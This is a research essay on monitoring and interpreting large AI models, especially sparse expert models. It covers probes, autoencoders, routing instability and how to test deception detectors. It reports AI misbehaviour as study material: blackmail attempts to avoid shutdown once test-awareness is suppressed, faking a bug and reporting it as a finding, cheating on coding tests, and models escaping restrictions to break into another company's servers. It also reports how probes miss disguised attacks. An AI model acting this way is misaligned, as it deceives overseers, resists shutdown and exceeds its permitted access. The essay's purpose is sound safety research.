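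Goodfire reports steering Kimi's reasoning as the model wrote it by turning features up and down. It gives demonstrations but no success rates and no comparison with random directions, which have matched real ones in at least one earlier steering experiment. The demonstrations are good evidence that outsiders can intervene in a trillion-parameter model, but weak evidence of how precisely they can do it.

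### How the tools for dense and sparse models compare

Dense models still have far better tools than sparse ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The suite has autoencoders for the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of every layer. It also has transcoders, which use a few active features to reproduce what a feed-forward layer computes from its input. Researchers can link transcoders across layers to trace how one feature leads to another, which separate autoencoders don't easily allow.

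The best public equivalent for sparse models is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It provides an autoencoder for the residual stream after every layer of seven Qwen models, two of which are sparse.

| Model | Dense or sparse | Parts of a layer covered | Layers | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27B | dense | attention output, feed-forward output, residual stream, transcoders | all | base and instruction-tuned |
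| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, five models up to 27B | dense | residual stream | all | base, except the 27B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | sparse | residual stream | all | base |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | sparse | one set of activations | 1 of 61 | finished |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1T) | sparse | residual stream | 1 of 61 | finished |

Coverage drops sharply as the models get larger. For safety work, the last column may matter more. *Qwen-Scope* trained its sparse-model autoencoders on base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. These autoencoders may have good features for weapons or violence but no good feature for refusal. McDougall and colleagues used a shortcut that might fix this. They took the autoencoders for base Gemma and trained them a little further on conversations generated by the instruction-tuned version. The method does not require a dense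 model.

*Qwen-Scope* also makes it unusually easy to compare the features of a dense model with those of a sparse one. The residual streams of the dense Qwen3-1.7B and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B both have 2,048 entries, and the suite includes an autoencoder for each with about 32,000 features, 50 of them active at a time. Researchers could therefore compare what the two dictionaries contain without a difference in dictionary size affecting the results. The models also differ in depth and ability, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of sparsity, but it would avoid a problem that affected the earlier crosscoder and probing studies.

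Some researchers have built their own autoencoders. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) extends autoencoders to a sparse model that mixes standard attention with recurrent layers, and uses the autoencoders' features to construct steering vectors. Such work is encouraging for the newest architectures, which increasingly combine several changes to the plain transformer.

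### Written reasoning in R1 and Claude

Many proposals for monitoring AI depend on reading a model's written reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers can test whether it does without access to the model's internals. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this on the open model R1 and on Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

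Researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

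A university group with access only to R1 would have correctly concluded that Claude's written reasoning usually leaves the hint out, but it would have overestimated how often Claude mentions it. In this case the error was dangerous, because it would have made Claude's written reasoning seem more reliable than it is. Two models are too few to show whether open models generally mention hints more often, and the difference could easily come from their training data or from how each developer rewarded its model's reasoning.

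When R1 follows a hint without mentioning it, outside researchers can also look for a feature that responds to the hint, suppress it while the model reasons, and see whether the answer changes back. They can't do this with Claude. Google DeepMind (2025) says *Gemma Scope 2* should help people study discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state, but that suite covers no model larger than 27 billion parameters.

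### Safety work on the newest open models

Developers of the largest open models have begun to publish some safety results. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack-related material from the data and reinforcement-learning tasks used for K3.1 Pro. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

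This experiment compares two versions of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that differ mainly in their safety measures, which in principle is the kind of comparison outsiders find hardest to run. Taken at face value, the measures doubled the model's failures on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. That isn't surprising, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and filtering the training data at this stage can't remove what K3 had already learned. Researchers would want the weights of both versions to find out whether the filtered model lacks the knowledge or just uses it less readily.

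iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests from three public tests, which Mistral says is the highest rate of any open model. Mistral also warns that the safeguards on its own service don't come with the weights, so anyone who hosts the model has to build their own. Outsiders who test the downloaded model are therefore testing a different system from the one Mistral's customers use. The problem is worse when researchers use an open model to represent a closed service with its own filters.

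The training data are missing as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight families, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, from open-source ones that also publish data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2.

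Having only the weights limits what researchers can learn about the causes of a model's behavior. Suppose K3.1 Pro sometimes cheats on programming tasks by editing the tests. The behavior might come from code in the pretraining data, or from a reinforcement-learning task that rewarded passing the tests by any means. Moonshot trained the model on tasks from hundreds of fields. A researcher can find the features that are active when the model cheats and perhaps suppress them, but can't remove the suspect task and retrain the model. A closed laboratory can do that with its own system, at least on a smaller scale.

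### What smaller sparse models can replace

Many experiments don't require a large model. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b have routers and experts, and each needs about as much memory as a dense model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMoE's training data is also published, so researchers can check whether an expert's speciality follows from that data. These models are well suited to testing whether a tool misses the experts, whether a steering vector disturbs the routing, or whether a safety repair survives when the old routing is restored.

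Shared services further reduce the hardware researchers need. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, hosts autoencoders that Andy Arditi trained on gpt-oss-20b's residual stream, with about 131,000 features per layer (Neuronpedia, *gpt-oss-20b*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, users can look up what each feature responds to and run new text through the model on the site's servers, so a student without a graphics processor can examine the internals of a sparse reasoning model.

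Goodfire published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each R1 feature, for people who can't run the model. People can use these to form a hypothesis about a feature, but testing it requires changing the feature and seeing what R1 does. Sharing resources can also spread mistakes. Goodfire first uploaded a faulty version of one autoencoder, which it replaced on 17 April. Anyone using the first file would have been interpreting the wrong features.

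Small sparse models differ from large ones mostly in degree, but the differences are large. The routing ratio of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b is four times DeepSeek-V3's, and DeepSeek-V3 also has a shared expert. Results about experts seem to depend on this ratio. When Herbst and colleagues labelled whole experts automatically, the labels were more accurate in models with sparser routing and often scored above 0.9 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, although that model also has smaller experts and more of them. A monitoring method that relies on labelled experts could therefore look worse on OLMoE than on a larger system. It could also look better on OLMoE if the larger system had a shared expert that handled much of the computation.

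The more serious limit of small sparse models is their ability. A problem that appears at scale may not appear in a small model, as with gpt-oss-20b and insecure code, and researchers can't use a small model to study behaviour on tasks it can't do. To study whether a model will recognise a safety test or hide a flaw in a long piece of software, they need one that is capable of doing so.

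## What has been observed in frontier laboratories' own systems

Frontier laboratories can study such behaviour directly by recording the activations of their own most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published results from inside production systems. These results show that several methods from small models still work in much larger ones, but they reveal little about the effect of sparsity. Engineers who train sparse models have provided more direct evidence of that effect by measuring how easily a router changes its selections.

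### Autoencoders in Claude and GPT-4o

Anthropic first used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, and many people doubted that the method would work on much larger models. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. The researchers could also use the features to steer the model.

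OpenAI later used an autoencoder to investigate emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, the model in which Betley and colleagues had first found it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features at the middle layer on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to 44 test prompts before and after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, such as incorrect instructions for car maintenance. From the thousand features whose responses had increased most, they picked the ten that gave them the most control over misalignment.

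One of the ten features, which the researchers call "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers used the same 44 prompts to choose the features and to measure their effect, which probably overstates the effect somewhat. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same features worked in several misaligned models.

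The autoencoder was trained only on pretraining text, yet its features were useful for studying a behaviour that appeared after fine-tuning. This is mildly encouraging for users of *Qwen-Scope*, whose autoencoders for sparse models were trained on base models.

In this case, open-model research followed work on a closed model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of before-and-after comparison in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. By steering single features, they raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that activated these features, and found many stories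 about villains and domination.

### Words that Claude has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises, introduces a way to read activations without training a dictionary of features. The Jacobian lens estimates how much a small change in a layer's residual stream would, on average, raise the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. For layer $\ell$ it uses the matrix

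$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token $t$, and the average covers token positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly. It dates from work on GPT-2 and is less reliable in early layers.

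When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

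In a further experiment, the researchers computed a direction for each hidden concept without the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. A probe could therefore detect a concept accurately from activity that has little effect on the model's answer.

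The most important safety result comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

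Claude's good behaviour in the original test therefore depended partly on recognising it as a test. It still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. The 7% blackmail rate is a rough estimate because the 180 runs came from only six prompts. But testing a small model that can't recognise a test would not have revealed this problem.

Anthropic also applied the lens to transcripts from its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, Claude failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as Claude changed its plan and "fake" before Claude had written any word suggesting deception. Individual transcripts can't show how often the same words appear when a model is behaving honestly.

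Another model was compared at four stages of training. On ordinary coding tasks, the lens almost never showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" in a normal version, but often showed them in versions on the way to learning to cheat. The words were already common after training on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. An alarm based on these words might therefore respond to a model's knowledge of cheating as well as to an intention to cheat.

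The lens also misses some of what a model does. When Claude read a Spanish passage, replacing the "Spanish" direction with "French" made it name French as the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that the lens might likewise miss a well-practised harmful behaviour.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the closest published case to that of the laboratory that wants to detect weapon requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the residual stream halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts but also tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly ordinary code.

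A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is −0.999, and the probe sees almost nothing unusual. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests looks at ten tokens at a time. For a window ending at token $t$, it computes

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

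where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight. The probe's reading is the highest $\bar{v}_t$ anywhere in the prompt, so a short harmful passage can trigger the alarm however much code surrounds it.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
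| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |

The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories to hide their purpose. The selected probe missed more than 40% of these and about a quarter of attacks that developed over several conversation turns. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

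Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. In the experiments, a combined system used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the requests on which the probe was least certain, about 8% of the total. The combined system made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

The attention probe came from earlier work on Gemma 2 9B, a small dense model, and Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on that model. On the short academic texts used with Gemma, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the ten-token version. A laboratory that chose a design from those results would have picked the ordinary probe, which missed 88% of the long attacks on Gemini.

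Sparsity is unlikely to be the main reason for the large difference between the two probes. They performed similarly on short attacks against Gemini, missing 10.0% and 8.6% respectively. The difference appeared only with long prompts, so a dense model given the same prompts would probably have shown it too.

### What these successes establish

The table shows where each idea came from and what kind of transfer the result supports.

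| System | Method | Earlier work | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoder | One-layer transformer | Method |
| GPT-4o | Comparing features before and after fine-tuning | Autoencoders in small models | Method, and later the phenomenon in open models |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Logit lens in GPT-2 | Method, and the phenomenon within one family |
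| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probes | Attention probe in Gemma 2 9B | Method, but not the ranking of designs |

Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether the models in the first three rows are sparse. If Sonnet 4.5 is dense, the lens results provide no evidence about sparse models. If it is sparse, they show that the lens works in at least one sparse model, but it might have worked better in a dense one. Measuring how much sparsity matters would require comparing a dense model with a matched sparse one, and none of these results includes that comparison.

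Gemini provides stronger evidence. Google has confirmed that Gemini 3 Flash is sparse, so Gemini 2.5 Flash very probably is too. The probes therefore show that monitoring through the residual stream can work well enough for use in a frontier system that is probably sparse. They don't show whether a probe on the neurons of a single expert would work.

The evidence for shared mechanisms is even weaker. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in Claude's middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Repeating this measurement on DeepSeek-V3 would require choosing which experts to run, and different experts might amplify different directions.

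### Failures that stay unpublished

Laboratories choose which internal experiments to publish, and they have several reasons to keep failures private. A failed project makes a less interesting paper, and describing a weak monitor could help attackers. Suppose laboratories try a method on 20 systems and it works on 10. If they publish nine of the successes and two of the failures, the published success rate is 82%, while the actual rate is 50%.

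Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real proportions of successes and failures. The papers include some negative results. Kramár and colleagues reported the miss rates of probes that performed badly, and Wang and colleagues found that training models to exploit flaws in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. But these failures appear in papers whose main result was a success, and a project in which nothing worked might never become a paper.

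Selection also happens within a paper. Kramár and colleagues report that they trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which is a sound procedure. But they chose which design to highlight after seeing the test results, so that design's reported error is probably a little too low.

With open models, other researchers can repeat an experiment and report if the result doesn't replicate. They have computed Jacobian lens readings for open models, and Neuronpedia hosts those readings. For Claude, Anthropic has published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes neuroscientists' views on the comparison with the brain. Outside commentary can expose a weak interpretation, but it can't replace repeating the measurements.

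### Routing changes during reinforcement learning

The clearest measurement of unstable routing comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had trouble training sparse models with reinforcement learning. The model first writes a large batch of responses, and training then uses them in several smaller groups, updating the weights after each. By the second group, the model being trained already differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio

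$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the old and updated models give to token $y_t$.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 10% of the experts Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base selected for the same response changed after an update. The model selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token, so about 38 selections per token would differ. If the changes were spread evenly and independently, 57% of the layers would have at least one new expert.

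Many of the replaced experts were probably near the cut-off and had little weight, which would limit the effect of each change. Together, though, the changes made the ratios fluctuate wildly and prevented GRPO from converging properly. Dense models don't have this problem because they have no routing.

The team's first solution, routing replay, stored the experts selected by the old model and forced the updated model to use them when calculating the ratios. Training then converged, but storing and transmitting the selections took extra memory and communication. Zheng and colleagues also suspected that reusing the old selections could limit the model's capacity.

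They replaced it with an algorithm called GSPO, which calculates one ratio for the whole response:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes ten times less likely, its ratio is 0.1, but $s$ is 0.998. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that $s$ stays stable even if a tenth of the tokens switch experts. It would if increases and decreases in probability roughly cancelled out. If all 100 affected tokens became ten times less likely, $s$ would fall to 0.79, far below the lower limit of 0.9997 that Zheng and colleagues used to decide when to ignore a response.

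GSPO keeps training stable when routing changes but doesn't prevent those changes, so a smooth training curve is no evidence that experts have kept their roles. Later reinforcement learning could make a list of the experts that help jailbreaks succeed, like the one Liang and colleagues used for their repair, outdated even if training appeared to go well.

Zheng and colleagues' figure covers only one update, so it can't show whether later updates restore the old selections. It supports a more modest claim than that of *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which describes such routing shifts as drastic and irreversible. The changes after 100 updates could be much larger than 10% or about the same, depending on whether the same few borderline experts keep replacing one another.

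Replay remains useful when developers change the routing on purpose. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps some of the usual experts and tries others while the model generates responses. During training, the method replays the stored expert path for each token. Without this step, training would adjust experts that were not used to generate the response.

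### When two experts nearly tie

Routing can change even when the weights stay the same, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a router chooses whichever of experts A and B has the higher score. A's score is the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004, while B's score is 1.01. If the computer starts with 1.00 and adds the small terms one at a time, it rounds each result back to 1.00, and the router selects B. If it adds the small terms first, it gets 0.016 and then a rounded total of 1.02, so the router selects A.

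The order of addition can depend on other people's requests, because a server processes many requests together and the size of the batch can change how its processors divide up a long sum. Real routers use more digits than this example, so the scores have to be much closer before rounding matters. But Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 480,000 routing decisions in a 10,000-token response. If only one in 100,000 were close enough to change, about five would still change.

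Some sparse systems also limit how many tokens an expert can process from each batch. When an expert is full, a token may skip it or be sent to another expert, so other users' text in the same batch can affect the answer even without rounding errors.

Rounding also affects dense models, because it can reverse the order of two almost equally likely next words. Sparse models have an additional source of variation at every MoE layer. Zheng and colleagues note that the software for training a model and the software for running it calculate slightly different probabilities, so developers usually recalculate the probabilities of the model's responses before using them for training.

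If expert B replaces expert A, a linear probe immediately after that layer changes by about

$$\Delta = g\, w \cdot \left(E_B(x) - E_A(x)\right)$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction and $g$ is the weight the router gives the expert. Suppose an alarm goes off above 2.0 and currently reads 2.3, of which A's full output contributes 0.8. B would contribute −0.4. If the router selects only one expert, the reading falls to 1.1 and the alarm stays silent.

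A single swap does less harm when the router selects more experts. The expert that loses a near-tie for the last place has the smallest weight, which is at most one half when the router selects two experts and one eighth when it selects eight, if the weights sum to one. With the same numbers and the largest possible weight, the reading would fall from 2.3 to 1.7 with two experts, which would still keep the alarm from going off, but only to 2.15 with eight. But as with steering, one swap can lead to others in later layers.

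A probe's sensitivity to routing changes also depends on how it combines token scores. If all tokens have equal weight, a change of 0.6 in one token's score changes the average over a 1,000-token prompt by 0.0006 and the average over a ten-token window by 0.06. The output of a probe that uses only the highest-scoring token could change by the full 0.6. The shorter windows that help a probe find an attack in a long prompt therefore make it more sensitive to routing changes. How much this matters for Gemini depends on how often its experts' routing scores nearly tie, which only Google can measure.

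Routing changes can also make a safety test less repeatable. Testers often make a model choose its most likely next word every time, expecting the same prompt to produce the same answer. Suppose a rare routing change makes the model comply with a harmful request in 1% of runs. A single run would miss the problem 99% of the time. A hundred independent runs would have a 63% chance of catching it, and 300 runs would have a 95% chance.

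Rounding a router's or expert's weights to fewer bits shifts the scores in the same way every time, unlike differences between batches, which vary from run to run. If a laboratory tests a 16-bit model and then serves a 4-bit version, tokens with nearly tied expert scores may consistently go to different experts in the version its customers use. Repeating the test on the 16-bit model would give steady results but would not reveal the difference.

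## What a laboratory should check on its own model

Rounding, batching and near-ties between experts affect each system differently, so a laboratory can measure their effects only on its own model. What else it has to check depends on what it wants to claim. If it uses a probe only as an alarm, it needs to know how often the probe misses and how often it raises a false alarm. If it claims to have removed a model's tendency to deceive, it also needs evidence about what causes the deception.

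| Claim | Test | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs in this model | Create situations that invite it and count how often it appears | The same situations without the incentive | It never appears, or appears just as often without the incentive |
| The tool reads or changes every relevant part, experts included | Make a small known change in each expert and look for it in the tool's output | Tokens that the router sent to other experts | Changes in some experts leave no trace |
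| The mechanism causes the behaviour here | Remove the mechanism while the model runs | A random change of the same size | The random change works about as well |
| The error rate holds in production | Run the same cases on the production servers | Repeated runs on the research servers | More results change than in the repeated runs |

Suppose a laboratory has a sparse model that selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and wants to use a probe for deceptive answers that researchers designed on Qwen3-8B. It can reuse the kind of training examples, the approximate depth of the layer and the method for combining token scores, but it has to retrain the probe on its own model's activations.

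### Collecting deceptive answers

A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken rather than deceptive. To get clear cases of deception, the laboratory could have its model play a car dealer whose instructions mention faulty brakes and promise a bonus for a sale. If a customer asks about faults and the model replies that there are none, the answer is deceptive.

A probe could do well on such cases without detecting deception, so the laboratory also needs to test it on honest answers that look similar. If the instructions never mention the brakes, denying a fault is honest, and a probe that merely responds to denials will raise a false alarm. A probe that merely responds to talk of faulty brakes will raise a false alarm when the model admits the fault. A linear probe could still pass both tests by adding the two clues together and flagging only answers that have both. The laboratory should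 include a version in which a mechanic has already repaired the brakes, so that both clues are present but the denial is honest.

The target model should write the answers itself. If it only reads lies written by Qwen3-8B, its activations may reflect reading about deception rather than deceiving. The test cases should also come from new situations, such as job references or insurance claims, because a probe trained and tested on car sales might have learned only patterns specific to car sales.

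The model might never deceive in these situations. If 300 independent runs produced no deceptive answers, that would support a rate below 1%, but only for situations like those tested, and the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. With no deceptive answers to test the probe on, the laboratory also couldn't measure how much deception it catches. The laboratory could instruct the model to lie, but a probe that detects those lies may miss lies the model tells without being instructed to.

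### How many test cases the probe needs

The laboratory should first use honest answers to set the alarm's threshold. With 10,000 honest answers, it could choose the score that 100 of them exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on that sample. The true rate for similar answers would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%, or between about 0.5% and 1.8% if the sample had only 1,000 answers. The threshold then has to stay fixed, because lowering it after seeing a missed lie would raise the false-alarm rate as well as the recall.

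If the probe's true recall is $r$, its chance of catching all of $n$ independent deceptive answers is $r^n$. To support a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs enough cases that a probe with a recall of only 95% would rarely catch them all:

$$0.95^{58} = 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} = 0.048$$

The smallest number that brings this chance below 5% is 59. But even a very good probe often fails such a strict test. The last column of the next table shows how often a probe with a true recall of 99% would pass.

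| Misses allowed | Independent deceptive answers needed | Chance that a probe with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The laboratory has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 59 cases, finds a miss and then adds 34 more cases, a weak probe gets a second chance to pass, so the stated confidence is too high.

The cases also have to be independent. Sixty answers might come from ten rewordings of each of six situations. If results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, the sixty answers provide about as much information as $60/(1 + 9 \times 0.5)$, or 11, independent cases. Eleven cases without a miss support a recall of only about 76%.

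A probe with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 1,000 deceptive ones. A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 950 of them, along with 9,990 honest answers, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The laboratory would need either to run a second, more thorough check on the flagged answers or to raise the threshold and measure recall again.

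### Whether the test reaches every expert

A test with 10,000 tokens sounds large, but the router divides them among many experts. With 8 of 256 selected, the average expert in each layer receives

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{8}{256} = 312.5$$

tokens. An expert that the router uses a tenth as often as average would receive about 31, possibly all from one or two answers. Giving it 300 would take about 96,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 sparse layers and so 14,848 routed experts, and a test can easily miss some of them.

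A rarely used expert has little effect on average recall. One that runs in only 2% of deceptive answers can cause at most two percentage points of missed cases. But an attacker can search for wording that sends tokens to it. The attack on OLMoE used a similar search to find wording that avoided the repaired experts. The laboratory can test rarely used experts by raising their router scores, although forcing a token through an unsuitable expert may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

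The laboratory also has to confirm that its software records what the experts do. It can add a known vector $v$ to one expert's output and check that the probe's reading just after that layer changes by

$$\Delta = g\,(w \cdot v)$$

where $g$ is the expert's routing weight and $w$ is the probe's direction. If $g$ is 0.1 and $w \cdot v$ is 2, the reading should rise by 0.2 for tokens that use the expert and stay the same for all others. No change at all would suggest that the software records the activations before the experts add their output. For tools that edit weights, the equivalent check is to compare every weight array before and after the edit.

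A probe halfway through the model can't detect what the experts in the second half contribute to the same token, so the laboratory should train probes at several depths. If only the later probes detect a certain kind of deception, a monitor in the middle layers will miss it.

### Testing whether the mechanism causes deception

A probe can be a useful alarm even if the activity it detects has no effect on the answer. But if the laboratory wants to suppress deception, it has to show that changing this activity changes the behaviour. It could remove the probe's direction from the residual stream while the model plays the dealer. If the share of deceptive answers fell from 40% to 15%, while removing random directions of the same size lowered it only to 38%, that would be good evidence that the activity helps cause the deception. If removing random directions lowered it to 16%, the fall would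 show only that the model is easy to disturb.

Because removing a direction can also change which experts run, the laboratory should repeat the experiment while forcing the model to use the original experts. If the share of deceptive answers then stays near 40%, most of the improvement came from changed routing, as it did in the OLMoE safety repair. The laboratory should also test the model on ordinary questions, because a model that can no longer write coherent answers will also give fewer deceptive ones.

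### Repeating the test in production and after training

The laboratory can check whether the error rate holds in production by running the same stored answers through its research and production systems. The production run should use the numerical precision that customers get and share batches with ordinary traffic, including at busy times, when experts may reach capacity.

Comparing the probe's results answer by answer is much more sensitive than comparing two averages. Suppose the probe catches 950 of 1,000 deceptive answers on the research servers and 941 on the production servers. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, a difference of nine could easily be chance. But if both servers are tested on the same answers, and the probe catches 12 only on the research servers and three only on the production servers, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the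 time. The loss would then probably be real, though small. Running the research system twice shows how many results change even when the settings stay the same.

Passing these tests once isn't enough, because later training can change both the behaviour and the routing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises testing only the final version of a model, just before public release. Such a test would have come too late to prevent an incident the paper cites from summer 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

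After each stage of training, the laboratory should first test the probe already in use, unchanged, to see whether it has become unreliable. It can then retrain the probe and test it on new answers from the updated model. Testing five stages with 59 cases each takes 295 deceptive answers. For 95% confidence in all five results together, the laboratory could demand 99% confidence in each, which takes 90 cases per stage, or 450 in total. If researchers study the missed cases to improve the probe, they need new cases for the next test.

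### Evaluators inside laboratories

Outsiders who read a laboratory's report on these checks can verify the arithmetic but not the measurements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that developers give independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents similar to what their employees have. In a first trial in March 2026, one person from the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't query the model involved.

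In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, but model architecture is off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also lists it among the subjects that employees may not discuss with METR. An earlier CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead says that Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from METR's publications.

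An evaluator testing the deception probe who doesn't know how many experts a model has, or whether it has any, can't tell whether the test reached all of them. As a compromise, Anthropic could tell METR how many test tokens the least-used component received, without saying how many components there are. METR would still have to trust that Anthropic had counted them all.

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Between them, their plans cover parts of several checks:

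- Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and other misbehaviour, so it could judge whether the laboratory has good examples of deceptive answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
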